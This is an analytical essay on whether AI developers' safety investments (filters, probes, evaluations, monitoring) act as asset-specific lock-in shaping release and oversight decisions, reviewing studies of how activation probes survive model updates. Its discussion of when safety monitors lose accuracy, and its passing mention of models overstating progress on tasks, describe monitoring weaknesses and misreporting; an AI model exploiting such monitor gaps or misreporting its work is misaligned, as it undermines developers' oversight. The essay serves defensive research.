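# Safety investments as dedicated assets and their effect on AI developers' release and oversight decisions

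## What developers invest in safety and why it might lock them in

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their safety investments are the money, computing power, staff time or knowledge they put into making a model safe or finding out whether it is. Some of this investment would be useful for any model the company might build, but some fits only one model, or one way of building models, and loses most of its value elsewhere.

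Transaction cost economics, whose best-known author is Oliver Williamson, tries to explain why firms buy some things on the market, make others themselves and get the rest through long-term contracts. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), a paper that applies the theory to AI-written software, lists the three features of a transaction that determine this choice in Williamson's account: asset specificity, uncertainty and frequency. Asset specificity, the degree to which an investment is worth more in its present use than in the next best one, matters most for safety spending. A supplier that builds a production line for one carmaker's parts cannot easily leave that carmaker, and both sides know it. Williamson counted "dedicated assets", roughly capacity that a supplier adds for one large customer, among such investments. If safety investments tie an AI developer to a model in a similar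 way, they should affect which models it releases and how closely it monitors them.

### How a model gets from training to use

Developers train a model in two broad stages. In pretraining, an algorithm runs a neural network on huge amounts of text and other data, adjusting its billions of internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts the next fragment well. The pretrained model can continue almost any text but is an unreliable assistant. Post-training then changes how it behaves. Staff supply examples of good answers, people or other models score new answers, and reinforcement learning (training by reward) makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

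Testing overlaps with training. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, to inform a decision about the model. For example, it might measure how far the model gets in breaking into a computer network, or whether the model truthfully reports on work it failed to finish. Several developers also publish a safety framework, a set of rules on which risks they test for and how they will respond to the results.

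Release can mean opening the model to the public through an app, selling other firms access to it for use in their software, or publishing the weights for anyone to run. Once the weights are published, the developer cannot recall them. The developer's own staff usually have the model before customers do, and may already be using it to write code. Once the model is in use, the developer monitors it, fixes problems and starts work on its successor. A model family is a series of models from one developer that share much of their design and training.

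Safety investment enters at every one of these stages. The main items are:

- Written behaviour specifications, which set out how a model should act, what it should refuse and whose instructions take priority. OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution.
- Alignment training, the part of post-training that brings the model's conduct into line with the specification. It takes data, graders and a lot of computing power.
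- Evaluations, including the simulated offices, networks and laboratories in which staff run them.
- Safeguards that filter requests. These are often smaller models that read what users ask and what the main model answers, and block, say, instructions for making a pathogen.
- Monitoring of the model in use: logs, automatic alarms, and people who read what the alarms bring up.
- Interpretability tools, which let researchers examine the computations inside a model instead of judging it by its answers alone.
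- Specialist staff, whose knowledge of how a particular model misbehaves may be on no one's balance sheet.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), uses much the same list. He ties the risk of misuse to the safeguards that developers install and how they test them. He ties the risk of losing control of a model to how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they will hold it back "when something looks wrong". The lock-in argument is about how investments in the other items affect the decision to hold a model back.

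### How much they spend

Searches in December 2026 found no developer's total safety spending in dollars. The closest figure they found was the share of computing power, or compute, that Anthropic uses for safety. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) gives a snapshot of how the company divides its compute. Safety work took about 6% of AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). AI-driven research and development took about 12%.

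The 6% is a company's own estimate for one week, and it leaves out salaries, which may be a large part of the cost of safety work. It also can't be converted to dollars using the available figures. Josh You of the research group Epoch AI found in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, but the 6% is not a share of that total. "Safety work" is also hard to define, because training that stops a model from ignoring instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell.

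Anthropic tracks compute because AI runs on it and because how developers divide it shows where they are putting their effort, Wheatley reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026). The company adds that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, so it could become a tool in any agreement to slow down. EconoTimes reports that one use the company discussed is reserving a share of resources for safety. Anthropic expects its numbers to shift if developers agree to slow down together, so the July figure is a poor guide to what a coordinated industry would allocate.

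### Release decisions and oversight decisions

In a release decision, a developer chooses whether to ship a finished or nearly finished model, delay it for more work, restrict it (to fewer users, fewer abilities or its own staff) or shelve it. Restriction to staff is now a real possibility. *AI*, a newsletter post by Parekh (2026), relays an Axios report that many people who work at OpenAI and Anthropic have come to doubt that it would be safe to release the strongest models the companies have in-house. Axios spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. The options under debate range from keeping future models for internal use only to not training new ones.

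Oversight means the checks a developer keeps on its models during training and use, such as monitoring and human review. Oversight decisions cover what to test, monitor, disclose and open to outsiders. A developer can give an outsider access without making all the evidence public. In autumn 2026, Anthropic gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, a high level of access to judge how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic kept the right to redact non-public information, and METR kept the right to disclose that redaction had happened and whether its findings relied on the redacted material, which they did. METR could freely state its highest-level conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions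 were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

Anthropic has also committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders from several organisations who verify safety practices and report incidents, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Amodei writes that this work has begun. He wants legislation to require embedded evaluators, risk assessments, and testing and auditing, which are mostly voluntary at present.

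### The argument in five premises

Lock-in occurs when the cost of switching keeps someone with an option they would not choose if they were starting over. The following argument for expecting it is an inference from Williamson's theory, not a published finding about AI companies.

1. Much safety spending is sunk: the developer cannot recover it, whatever it decides next.
2. Much of it is specific to one model, one model family or one design.
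3. A developer that changes course therefore destroys value.
4. Developers weigh that loss when they decide on release and oversight.
5. The developer's situation resembles that of a buyer and a seller whom specific assets bind together.

Premise 1 is almost obviously true for staff time and for compute already used, but it is false for the chips themselves. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI lab that divides a growing stock of compute among capability research, safety research and customers, and can expand its safety work by taking compute from either of the other two. Chips that run evaluations in the morning can serve customers in the afternoon, so the developer has sunk only the chip time already used for evaluations.

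The second premise is less secure. A filter tuned on one model's answers may work badly on the next model, but the method for building filters can be reused. Amodei's hope for a "Race to the Top" depends on such reuse, since it assumes that other companies can adopt safety techniques once they are published. In Gan's model, safety research likewise builds knowledge that reduces later hazard. By contrast, *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) describes how AI tools and the arrangements for checking them become adapted to each other. An audit assistant becomes more valuable when a firm ties it to its own evidence standards, review history and sign-off procedures, and the review procedures become more valuable once AI assembles the evidence, so neither remains generic. Something similar plausibly happens between a model and the monitoring around it, though the paper's cases are auditors and clinicians,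 not AI developers.

Premise 3 follows from the first two, as an invented example shows. A developer can build on design A, which will earn 100, or design B, which will earn 110. Each needs a safety investment of 30. If the developer has not yet invested in either, it chooses B, for a net 80 against 70. Now suppose it has already spent the 30 on A and none of that investment carries over to B. Finishing A earns 100 at no further cost, while B earns 110 less a new 30, which is 80, so the developer stays with A. In general, switching is worthwhile only if B's extra earnings exceed (1 − s) × C, where C is the cost of the safety investment that B needs and s is the share of it that the old investment already covers. Here the extra earnings are 10 and C is 30, so the developer switches only if more than two thirds carries over. The developer can be locked in even though it compares only future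 costs and earnings, and so avoids the sunk-cost fallacy of trying to recover money already spent.

Lock-in might also weaken, because C in the formula can fall. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026), on business software, argues that AI makes it cheaper for firms to produce applications that fit only their own needs, provided that someone can spell those needs out. This is harder when requirements are tacit, changing or contradictory. If AI agents can rebuild an evaluation suite for a new design in a few days, developers would lose very little by switching. Whether agents can do this probably depends on how much of the old suite relied on unwritten judgement, which may be a lot in safety work.

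The evidence for premise 4, which concerns what decision-makers have in mind, is indirect. AI safety researchers often assume that a developer will give up only so much usefulness for safety and picks the measures that add the most safety within that limit. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes this assumption and notes that it need not hold, since developers may choose in other ways. Where it holds, it gives premise 4 some support, because an existing safeguard needs only upkeep, so the developer would favor it over a slightly better one that staff have yet to build.

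Developers' accounts of themselves are inconsistent. Amodei says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Yet *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's share-offering papers, finds Anthropic "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety". Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company's legal duty as a public benefit corporation to balance stockholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects and against its stated public purpose. A board with that duty has grounds to accept a financial loss. Premise 4, however, requires a loss from safeguards going to waste, and neither Amodei's remark nor Mowshowitz's complaint is about that.

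The fifth premise looks the weakest. Williamson's hazard arises because the return on one party's investment depends on what another party does. A developer that builds safeguards for its own model is both buyer and seller, so it has no other party to fear. Combining buyer and seller in one firm is the theory's usual remedy for the hazard. Any similar hazard has to come from a large customer, a cloud partner, or perhaps a team inside the company whose work is valuable only if the company keeps a particular design.

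### Towards release or towards caution

Even if all five premises hold, they don't establish whether the investment favors release or restraint. Suppose a developer has finished request filters for a new model when a late evaluation gives a worrying result. The filters yield nothing until customers use the model, so shelving it would strand them and delaying it would postpone their return. A quick repair that lets the model ship starts to look attractive. Uncomfortably, the developer that invested the most in such safeguards has the most to lose by holding back.

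But the same developer owns an evaluation suite, employs people who know how to run it and has interpretability tools that work on this model. Another round of tests takes it some compute and a few weeks, while a company starting from nothing would need months. Because further testing takes little extra effort, the developer should test more thoroughly. The return on a test is information, which the developer gets whether or not it releases the model.

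The direction of the effect therefore probably depends on what the developer bought. Filters on customers' requests are useful only after release, and evaluations are useful mostly before it. Monitoring is useful wherever the model runs, so the internal-only option that Parekh describes would use the monitoring but not the customer filters. Time also matters, because even a cheap test takes weeks and competition can put a developer that waits at a disadvantage, as in Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's model of racing firms, described in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

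### What researchers have studied so far

Searches in December 2026 found no study that applies the idea of dedicated assets to AI safety tools, and none that measures whether past safety spending changes a developer's later decisions. The closest work, *Redrawing the AI Map*, applies Williamson's reasoning to evidence, review and sign-off, and argues that whoever controls such an asset will invest more in it if they can keep the returns. It covers firms that use AI in accountable professions, so it does not address what a developer does with a model that fails a test.

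Economic models of safety investment address other questions. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* models a game between a general-purpose producer, who moves first, and a specialist who adapts the technology to a field such as medicine or law. Each decides how much to invest in performance and in safety, bears its own costs and takes a share of the revenue. Gan asks whether extra compute for safety should come from serving customers or from capability research. At the model's baseline budget, taking it from serving customers, and taking more of it early, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower.

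One of Gan's side results is relevant to lock-in. Among the tested rules that hold compute shares constant, committing before anyone knows how well the safety technology will work has only a small downside, unless safety work also advances capability. This is mildly reassuring about early commitment, but the commitment is to a share of compute, which a lab can use for any design it likes. The lock-in argument concerns what the compute has already produced.

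A direct test would require records of what a developer had spent on safeguards for a given model when it made the decision, how much of that spending would have carried over to the alternative, and what else influenced the decision. Only the companies hold such records. METR's experience with a different question suggests that an outsider might see them and still be unable to publish the findings.

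## Asset specificity and dedicated assets

The less of a safety investment that carries over to a different model, the higher its asset specificity. Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, applies the term to durable investments that are made to support a particular transaction and would lose much of their value if it ended early.

### Why redeployability matters more than fixed and variable costs

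Accountants call a cost fixed if it stays the same when output changes, and variable if it rises and falls with output. Williamson thinks this distinction misses what matters in a contract, which is whether the money can be recovered if the contract ends. A general-purpose building in a good location is a fixed cost, but its owner can let it to someone else. Lorries and aircraft are similar. Wages are a variable cost, yet some of them pay for time in which workers learn skills that only their present employer can use, and that money is lost when a worker leaves.

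Williamson therefore asks whether the owner can redeploy an asset, that is, move it to another use or user with little loss of value. If both sides can redeploy their assets, neither loses much when a deal breaks down. If they can't, they have a reason to keep the deal going and to want safeguards before they invest. Specificity causes trouble only when circumstances change in ways the parties could not foresee and some people are willing to exploit the change. Even very specific assets would be safe if everyone could write a contract for every contingency or trust everyone else completely.

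Firms accept the risk because specialised assets often make production cheaper. They can partly choose how specialised those assets are. Williamson (2009) notes in his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, that the parties can redesign a product to have fewer specific features, with some loss of performance. AI developers have a similar choice. A monitor that reads only what a model writes should work with almost any model. One that reads the internal activity of a particular network might catch more, but staff would have to refit it for the next network.

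### Four kinds of specificity

Williamson distinguishes four kinds:

- Site specificity arises when firms put successive stages of production side by side to save on transport and stocks. The storage tanks at an oil refinery are an example, because they would probably fetch no more than their scrap value if the refinery closed.
- Physical asset specificity comes from the design of the asset, as with a die (a shaped metal tool) that makes one particular component.
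- Human asset specificity comes from learning on the job. Williamson quotes the economist Alfred Marshall on a head clerk whose knowledge of the business may be worthless to any other firm, although the clerk's departure could cost the present one several times the salary.
- Dedicated assets are general-purpose capacity that a supplier adds only because it expects one customer to buy a large amount. Crocker and Masten (1996), in *Regulation and Administered Contracts Revisited*, give the example of a coal mine that sets aside capacity for one large electricity company.

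The remedy depends on the kind of specificity. Neighbouring plants usually end up with one owner. A buyer can own the dies and move them to a new supplier if the old one proves difficult. Firms tend to employ people with firm-specific skills instead of contracting with them job by job. For dedicated assets, Williamson expects the two firms to stay separate and to protect the supplier in other ways, for example by having the customer take on a similar risk.

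The Nobel lecture adds two more kinds, brand-name capital and temporal specificity. An asset is temporally specific when its value depends on timing. An evaluation result is arguably temporally specific, since it is worth most before the release decision it informs.

### What makes an asset dedicated

Williamson defines a dedicated asset as "a discrete investment in generalized (as contrasted with special purpose) production capacity" that the supplier would not make without the prospect of selling a significant amount to a specific customer. A coal mine opened to supply one large customer, for example, could serve another buyer equally well, but the supplier may struggle to sell so much coal elsewhere. If the customer leaves early, the supplier is left with a large amount of excess capacity that it can sell only at distress prices. Crocker and Masten point out that this depends on a thin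 market, with few other buyers for that much coal.

Suppose a mine adds capacity for a million tonnes a year, which one electricity company will buy at $50 a tonne. If the company leaves, other buyers will take 200,000 tonnes at $50 and the rest only at $30. The mine then loses $20 on each of 800,000 tonnes, or $16 million a year. If other buyers would take the whole million at $50, it loses nothing. The shafts and machines are the same in both cases, so whether they are dedicated assets depends on how much other buyers would take and at what price.

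Klein (2009), in *Asset specificity and holdups*, describes how Fisher Body greatly expanded its capacity in 1919 to supply car bodies to General Motors. There was no open market for car bodies, so Fisher could not have switched the new plants to other carmakers immediately or without cost. Economists class this capacity as a dedicated asset. The tools and dies for General Motors' bodies were also highly specialised, but General Motors had bought and owned them, so Fisher had not put its own money at risk in them. Klein acknowledges that economists still dispute the facts of the case and what they mean.

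There is broader evidence that firms consider specificity when they write contracts. Joskow (1987), in *Contract Duration and Relationship-Specific Investments*, examined 277 contracts between coal suppliers and electricity companies and found that the parties signed longer contracts where relationship-specific investments mattered more. By 2006 researchers had run more than 800 tests of transaction cost economics, and the reviews Williamson cites found that the results broadly supported the theory.

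### The fundamental transformation

A buyer may start with a dozen equally good suppliers and still end up dependent on one. Williamson calls this change the fundamental transformation. At first, several suppliers bid for the contract, and competition keeps the price down. The winner then buys equipment that suits this buyer, and its staff learn how the buyer works. When the contract comes up for renewal, a rival would still have to buy such equipment and learn how the buyer works, so it no longer competes on equal terms. The dependence often runs both ways, because the supplier's equipment is worth less to anyone else and the buyer can't get the product as cheaply elsewhere. If the winner makes no investment specific to the buyer, it may still keep the contract for years, but only by matching what its rivals offer.

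Some of the investment is unplanned. People on both sides develop a specialised language and come to trust each other. The Nobel lecture gives learning by doing as an example of specificity that emerges only once the contract is under way.

An AI developer and the outside organisation that evaluates its models could come to depend on each other. The developer might start with several equally competent evaluators to choose from. After a year, the one it chose would know the developer's logs, its internal tools and the odd habits of its models, which a newcomer might need months to learn. Much of that knowledge would be worth less at any other company. Either side could use this dependence to bargain for better terms.

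Williamson's account applies only in part to a developer's choice between model designs. Several designs may look equally good at the start, but once staff have built monitoring and interpretability tools around one of them, the others are at a disadvantage. This matches the loss of equal terms that Williamson describes, but his point about bargaining mostly doesn't apply, because a design is not a supplier that can demand a higher price at renewal.

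### Quasi-rents and sunk costs

The amount at stake in such a relationship is the quasi-rent, the value an existing asset yields in its present use above what it would yield in its next best use. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, illustrate it with a printing press. A publisher pays the owner of the press $5,500 a day. Running the press costs $1,500, which leaves $4,000, exactly the daily cost of having bought it, so the owner makes no unusual profit. If the only alternative is to move the press elsewhere, where it would be worth $1,000 a day, the quasi-rent is $3,000 a day.

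But if a second publisher would pay $3,500 to use the press where it stands, the first publisher can push the price down by at most $2,000 before the owner does better by switching. Klein and colleagues call this $2,000 the potentially appropriable part of the quasi-rent. It is also the quasi-rent measured against the owner's best available alternative.

This dependence doesn't require a monopoly in the usual sense. Even if any number of firms are free to make presses, the owner depends on the publisher because this press is already in place. When Klein and colleagues wrote, the effect on ownership was visible in publishing. Newspapers generally owned their presses because they needed one nearby and at short notice. Book publishers generally did not, because they could plan ahead and use a press anywhere in the country.

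The quasi-rent on an asset can differ from its sunk cost. Suppose a developer's monitoring system cost 100. It is worth 90 with the present model family and 25 with the best alternative, after subtracting the cost of the cheapest way to adapt it. If the developer could also recover only 25 of what it spent, the sunk cost is 75, but switching loses 65, which is the quasi-rent. The difference of 10 is the gap between what the system cost and what it is worth in its present use. The developer has lost that 10 whichever family it chooses, so only the 65 should affect the choice.

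Sunk cost and specificity can also each occur without the other. Suppose a developer spends staff time worth 20 on a guide to investigating alarms. Nobody would buy the guide, so the whole 20 is sunk, but if the guide is equally useful with every model family, the developer loses nothing by switching. Now suppose a supplier sells the developer a filter for 100 with a full money-back guarantee, and the filter is worth 130 with the present family and nothing with any other. The developer has sunk nothing, yet it gives up 30 if it returns the filter and switches. Premise 1 of the lock-in argument is roughly that nearly all safety spending is sunk. Even if that is true, it doesn't follow that much of the spending is specific, which is premise 2.

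### Classifying safety investments

The table below applies Williamson's categories to AI developers' safety investments. The classification is an inference from his definitions, which he developed for assets such as refineries and factories.

| Safety investment | Closest kind | What a change of model or customer would waste |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment training already carried out | Physical | The changes to one model's weights, though not the examples and graders behind them |
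| Interpretability tools for one network | Physical | The fit to that network, though not the general method |
| Filters and alarms tuned on one model's answers | Physical | The tuning |
| Evaluators' tacit knowledge | Human | Familiarity with one model's habits |
| A secure test room on a government's premises | Site | The room, if the government ends the arrangement |
| Staff or computing power added for one large customer or government | Dedicated | Capacity that no other customer wants at a similar price |
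| Simulated offices and networks for evaluations | Mostly redeployable | Connections to one model's tools |
| Written behaviour specifications | Mostly redeployable | Passages about abilities that only one model has |

Interpretability tools are probably the clearest case of physical specificity. Each network gets its weights from its own training, and two networks can represent the same idea through different patterns of internal activity. A tool that labels one network's patterns is therefore something like a die made for one component. Williamson recommends that the buyer own such dies. A developer that builds its own interpretability tools already owns them, so no supplier can threaten to withhold them. But ownership protected General Motors only against a difficult supplier. The dies still became scrap if it stopped making the car, and this kind of loss might lock a developer in to a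 model.

Evaluators' tacit knowledge, what they know but have not written down, is like that of Marshall's clerk. Someone who has tested a model for a year may recognise at once when its reports overstate its progress on a task. Unlike general skill in designing tests, this familiarity with one model's habits may not be useful with other models. Because the knowledge builds up during ordinary work, a developer could easily underestimate it.

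An investment is a dedicated asset in the strict sense only if it is made for a particular customer. Suppose a government will use a developer's model only if people review every conversation that the automatic alarms flag, so the developer recruits and trains 40 reviewers. If the government leaves and other customers' traffic provides work for only 10 of them, the developer loses what it spent on recruiting and training the other 30. Their future wages are not part of the loss, because the developer can stop employing them. Any computing power it added for the same government is a dedicated asset only if nobody else would buy it at a similar price, so it does not qualify when other customers are waiting for capacity.

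In everyday speech, a safety team is "dedicated" if it does nothing else. Computing power that a developer reserves for safety work is dedicated in that sense, but not in Williamson's, because the developer can still redeploy the chips.

### A laboratory that serves several model families

Some investments are harder to classify, such as Williamson's example of an oil refinery's quality-control laboratory. The owner could keep the equipment redeployable by putting the laboratory on wheels, at extra expense. But the staff would still be hard to redeploy if testing well depends on knowing that refinery's peculiarities. Williamson expects the refinery to own the laboratory unless both the equipment and the staff can move with little loss.

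An AI developer can also make its evaluation laboratory reusable across models by building a standard interface through which any model can enter the same simulated office or network. Suppose such a laboratory serves model families A and B and cost 100, with 70 spent on equipment both families use, 15 on equipment only A can use and 15 on equipment only B can use. If the developer drops A, it wastes the 15 spent on A alone. Part of the shared laboratory may also sit idle if the developer made it large because it expected A to need a lot of testing. This idle capacity is perhaps the closest a developer can come to having a dedicated asset without an outside customer, since the equipment is general-purpose but its size was justified by one expected user. The comparison is imperfect because the developer itself decides whether to drop A, whereas an outside customer makes its own decision to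 leave.

The loss also depends on what the developer would move to. If A and B share a basic design and the developer switches to a different one, much of the shared 70 might also be useless. A rival company that bought the laboratory might find that everything in it relied on the seller's internal software. The same laboratory can therefore be slightly specific to a model family, largely specific to a design and almost wholly specific to the company. Only the losses from changing model or design matter for premise 2, because a tool that works with all of a developer's models, but no other company's, doesn't tie the developer to any one of them.

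### Accountability assets

The central term in *Redrawing the AI Map* is accountability assets, meaning the evidence trails, review procedures, sign-off rights and evaluation records that let an organisation defend an AI-supported decision and assign responsibility for it. The paper predicts that the more these assets and an AI system depend on each other, which it calls cospecialisation, the more likely the organisation is to keep control of evidence, review and sign-off, even when outside software does some of the work. The predicted effect is weaker where the dependence is only an avoidable design choice.

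The paper also suggests measuring cospecialisation as the share of logs, review procedures and similar infrastructure that an organisation must tailor to one AI capability instead of reusing across models. A developer could calculate this share for its own safety infrastructure, which would come close to measuring what premise 2 is about. It would still need to know how much work the tailoring takes, because tailoring half of a monitoring system might take an afternoon or a year.

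None of the paper's propositions has yet been tested empirically, and its illustrative cases do not include frontier developers. The paper predicts who will control the assets, which is a different question from whether a company will stay with a model because of them.

### How far the definitions support premise 2

Definitions alone establish only a weak version of premise 2, that some safety spending is specific to one model. Alignment training that has already changed a model's weights is specific to that model, because the result exists only in those weights. A tool that staff have fitted to one network is also specific to it to some degree, almost by definition. But premise 2 says that *much* safety spending is specific, which depends on these items' share of the total and on how much it costs to refit them to another model. If most of the money goes on test environments, general methods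 and specifications, premise 2 could be false even if every interpretability tool is highly specific. Only measurements of how much carries over from one model to another can settle this.

The term "dedicated asset" fits the reviewers and computing power that a developer adds for one large customer, provided that no one else would use the capacity. Most safety infrastructure doesn't meet that definition. Where it is specific at all, this is mostly because of how it was built or what staff have learned, which makes it a case of physical or human specificity. If a developer trains reviewers for one government, it loses that investment when the government leaves, even if the model stays in service for years. An interpretability tool built for one network becomes useless when the developer retires the network, even if every customer stays. A developer with many dedicated assets therefore has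 reason to keep its largest customers happy, while one with many model-specific tools has reason to avoid changing its model's design.

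## Which safety investments carry over to another model

The cost of switching is (1 − s) × C, where s is the share of the new model's safety needs that the old investment covers. Premise 2 means that s is low. Published experiments measure parts of s, mostly on small open models, whose weights anyone can download. The results depend on the kind of investment and on how much the new model differs from the old one.

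### Behaviour specifications and training data

A behaviour specification is a text, so a developer can train any model towards it. On its Transparency Hub, a public summary of its models' tests and safeguards, Anthropic (2026) gives the same constitution as the goal of post-training for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, which differ in ability and speed. A developer may have to revise its specification when a model gains new abilities, but that also applies to a successor in the same family.

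Training has to be repeated for each new model. Example answers that staff wrote for the old model are still useful for training a new one. Scores that graders gave to the old model's answers are less useful, because the new model makes different mistakes. In reinforcement learning, the new model generates new answers to be scored, so the developer can reuse its prompts and grading models but has to pay for the computing power again. That expense is a reason to keep an existing model rather than train a new one, but it matters much less when choosing between two new models, since both need the training.

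Even safety changes to a model's weights can sometimes be reused, but only within narrow limits. *SafeGene* (2026) addresses models that lose some of their safety when a customer fine-tunes them (trains them further on new data). The method compares an aligned model with a degraded one and turns the difference into an adapter, a small component added to the model. After fine-tuning for a new task, the user only needs to readjust the adapter's coefficients. In experiments, the adapter made attacks on the fine-tuned models much less successful and preserved their accuracy on the task. However, it transfers only between tasks within one model family, so the result is not evidence that alignment training can carry over to a model with a different design.

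### Filters on requests and answers

Even a filter that reads only text needs new tests when the model changes, because a more capable model may give dangerous answers unlike any in the filter's training examples. A filter that reads activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a request, may also need refitting.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's tests and safeguards, describes a system that combines a probe with a separate language model. The probe is a small classifier that reads Claude's activations to screen all traffic for harmful cybersecurity requests. It sends suspicious traffic to the language model, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block the conversation. To train these filters, Anthropic collected exchanges that broke its rules, adapted them to resemble the jailbreaks (tricks for getting round safeguards) that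 worried it most, and kept adding attacks from automated testers.

Anthropic has reused these safeguards across successive models. Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026 with safeguards that blocked sensitive cybersecurity and biology requests and sent them to the less capable Opus 4.8, SecurityWeek reported. Anthropic then applied Fable 5's cyber classifier to Opus 5, changing it only to let customers look for vulnerabilities in source code. Opus 5.5 followed on 22 September with safeguards that enforce the same cyber policy, according to its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026).

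Six days later the cheaper Sonnet 5.5 became the first Sonnet to launch with cyber safeguards like those for Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic added them because the model's cyber abilities were comparable to those of Opus 5 (*Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5*, 2026). Higher-risk cyber requests to Sonnet 5.5 visibly fall back to Sonnet 5 (Constantin, *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5*, 2026). Anthropic had already given Sonnet 5 safeguards similar to those on Opus 4.7 and 4.8, so sharing safeguards between tiers was not entirely new.

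Anthropic also reuses biology filters across models. Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 have the filters from Opus 5, while the more capable Opus 5.5 has the broader safeguards from Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Anthropic seems to choose filters based on what a model can do, which would be difficult if each filter worked on only one network.

This is good evidence that a company can reuse filters across its own models, but weak evidence about how much that costs. Anthropic's published accounts don't give the cost of refitting the probe for each model. For Opus 5.5, the company temporarily chose a wider safety margin against jailbreaks while it worked to reduce false alarms, so some tuning remained after launch. The models may also share much of their design, in which case their history can't show whether the filters would carry over to a different design.

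Under the fallback arrangement, Anthropic still gets some return on what it spent making the older Sonnet 5 safe, as long as that model handles the requests that Sonnet 5.5 may not answer.

### Probes after a model update

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Google has also added probes to its Gemini products. A typical probe computes a score w·h + b from the model's activations h and flags the request if the score reaches a threshold T. Researchers fit w and b using requests that people have labelled harmful or harmless. When the model changes, harmful requests may no longer score higher than harmless ones, or all the scores may shift so that T is too high or too low.

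In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two open models, froze the probes and altered the models in up to twelve ways. Duan measured how well the probes ranked requests using AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random harmful example above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. Quantization, which stores weights less precisely to make a model cheaper to run, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 2% of cases. Fine-tuning lowered it that much in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. Probes for private information were the most fragile, and probes that separate unsafe requests from ones that merely sound unsafe were the most stable.

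The damage was easy to repair. New probes trained on the altered models recovered most of the lost accuracy, so fine-tuning had mostly moved the relevant information without erasing it. Duan also fitted a mapping between old and new activations, using unlabeled requests. This mapping repaired all 111 damaged cases in the repair test, though the standard was fairly lenient because a repair had to either recover half the lost AUROC or bring it above 0.70.

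A probe can keep its AUROC after a model update and still raise too many false alarms to be practical. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds so that 1% of harmless prompts raised an alarm, then replaced each model with another public version. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, but the false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 cases and fell by at least half in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%. For a service with a million harmless requests a day, that rise would mean about 151,000 false alarms a day instead of 10,000.

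Resetting the threshold corrects the false-alarm rate with little work. Staff run stored harmless prompts through the new model and set the threshold at the score that only 1% of them reach. In all nine cases of the study's first phase, this returned the rate to its target without any new labels. Mapping the activations did not replace this step, because one version of it left the rate off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in every case that Shire and Kim tested. A developer may therefore need both repairs.

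Probes also seem to keep working after larger changes within a model family. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tested probes from base models in four families on two successors of each, one trained to follow instructions and one trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Accuracy stayed similar, although thresholds needed recalibrating for each new dataset. On one of the two test sets, the probes had a much smaller advantage over a classifier that read only the words. Where the advantage is that small, a developer could use a text filter and avoid most of the refitting.

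### Probes on independently trained models

When different companies train two networks from scratch, a given position in one network's activations has no particular relation to the same position in the other's. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) reports that ordinary probes did no better than chance when moved between a Llama and a Mistral model of the same width and depth.

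Their remedy is to describe each request by its distances from a fixed set of example requests, called anchors, much as one might locate a town by its distances from known landmarks. If g(x) collects the activations from all layers for request x, the distance to anchor a is the angle between g(x) and g(a):

arccos( g(x)·g(a) / (|g(x)| |g(a)|) )

With 600 anchors, every request becomes 600 numbers, whatever the size of the network. Staff can use an old probe on a new model after running the anchors through that model once, without any labels.

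Bakker and Louizos tested how well probes carry over between models, using six open models with between 3 and 8 billion weights. In one safety test, probes scored an AUROC of 94.9% on the model they were trained on and 86.4% on another. Guessing gives 50%, so the moved probes kept 81% of their advantage over guessing (36.4 of 44.9 points). The average share kept across both safety tests was 85%. This average measures accuracy kept rather than cost avoided, so it is not an estimate of s. A monitor that has lost 15% of its advantage over guessing might miss too much to be usable, and the losses were larger when the researchers allowed only 10% false alarms.

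Results on models outside the original six varied much more. In the same safety test, the moved probes scored between 57.5% and 79.2%, though these figures are imprecise because the newer models gave few unsafe answers. The clearest failure was a probe that predicts whether a model will solve a mathematics problem correctly. It scored 52.4% on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, close to guessing. Probes trained on that model reached about 78.5%, so the model did contain the information that the moved probe failed to detect.

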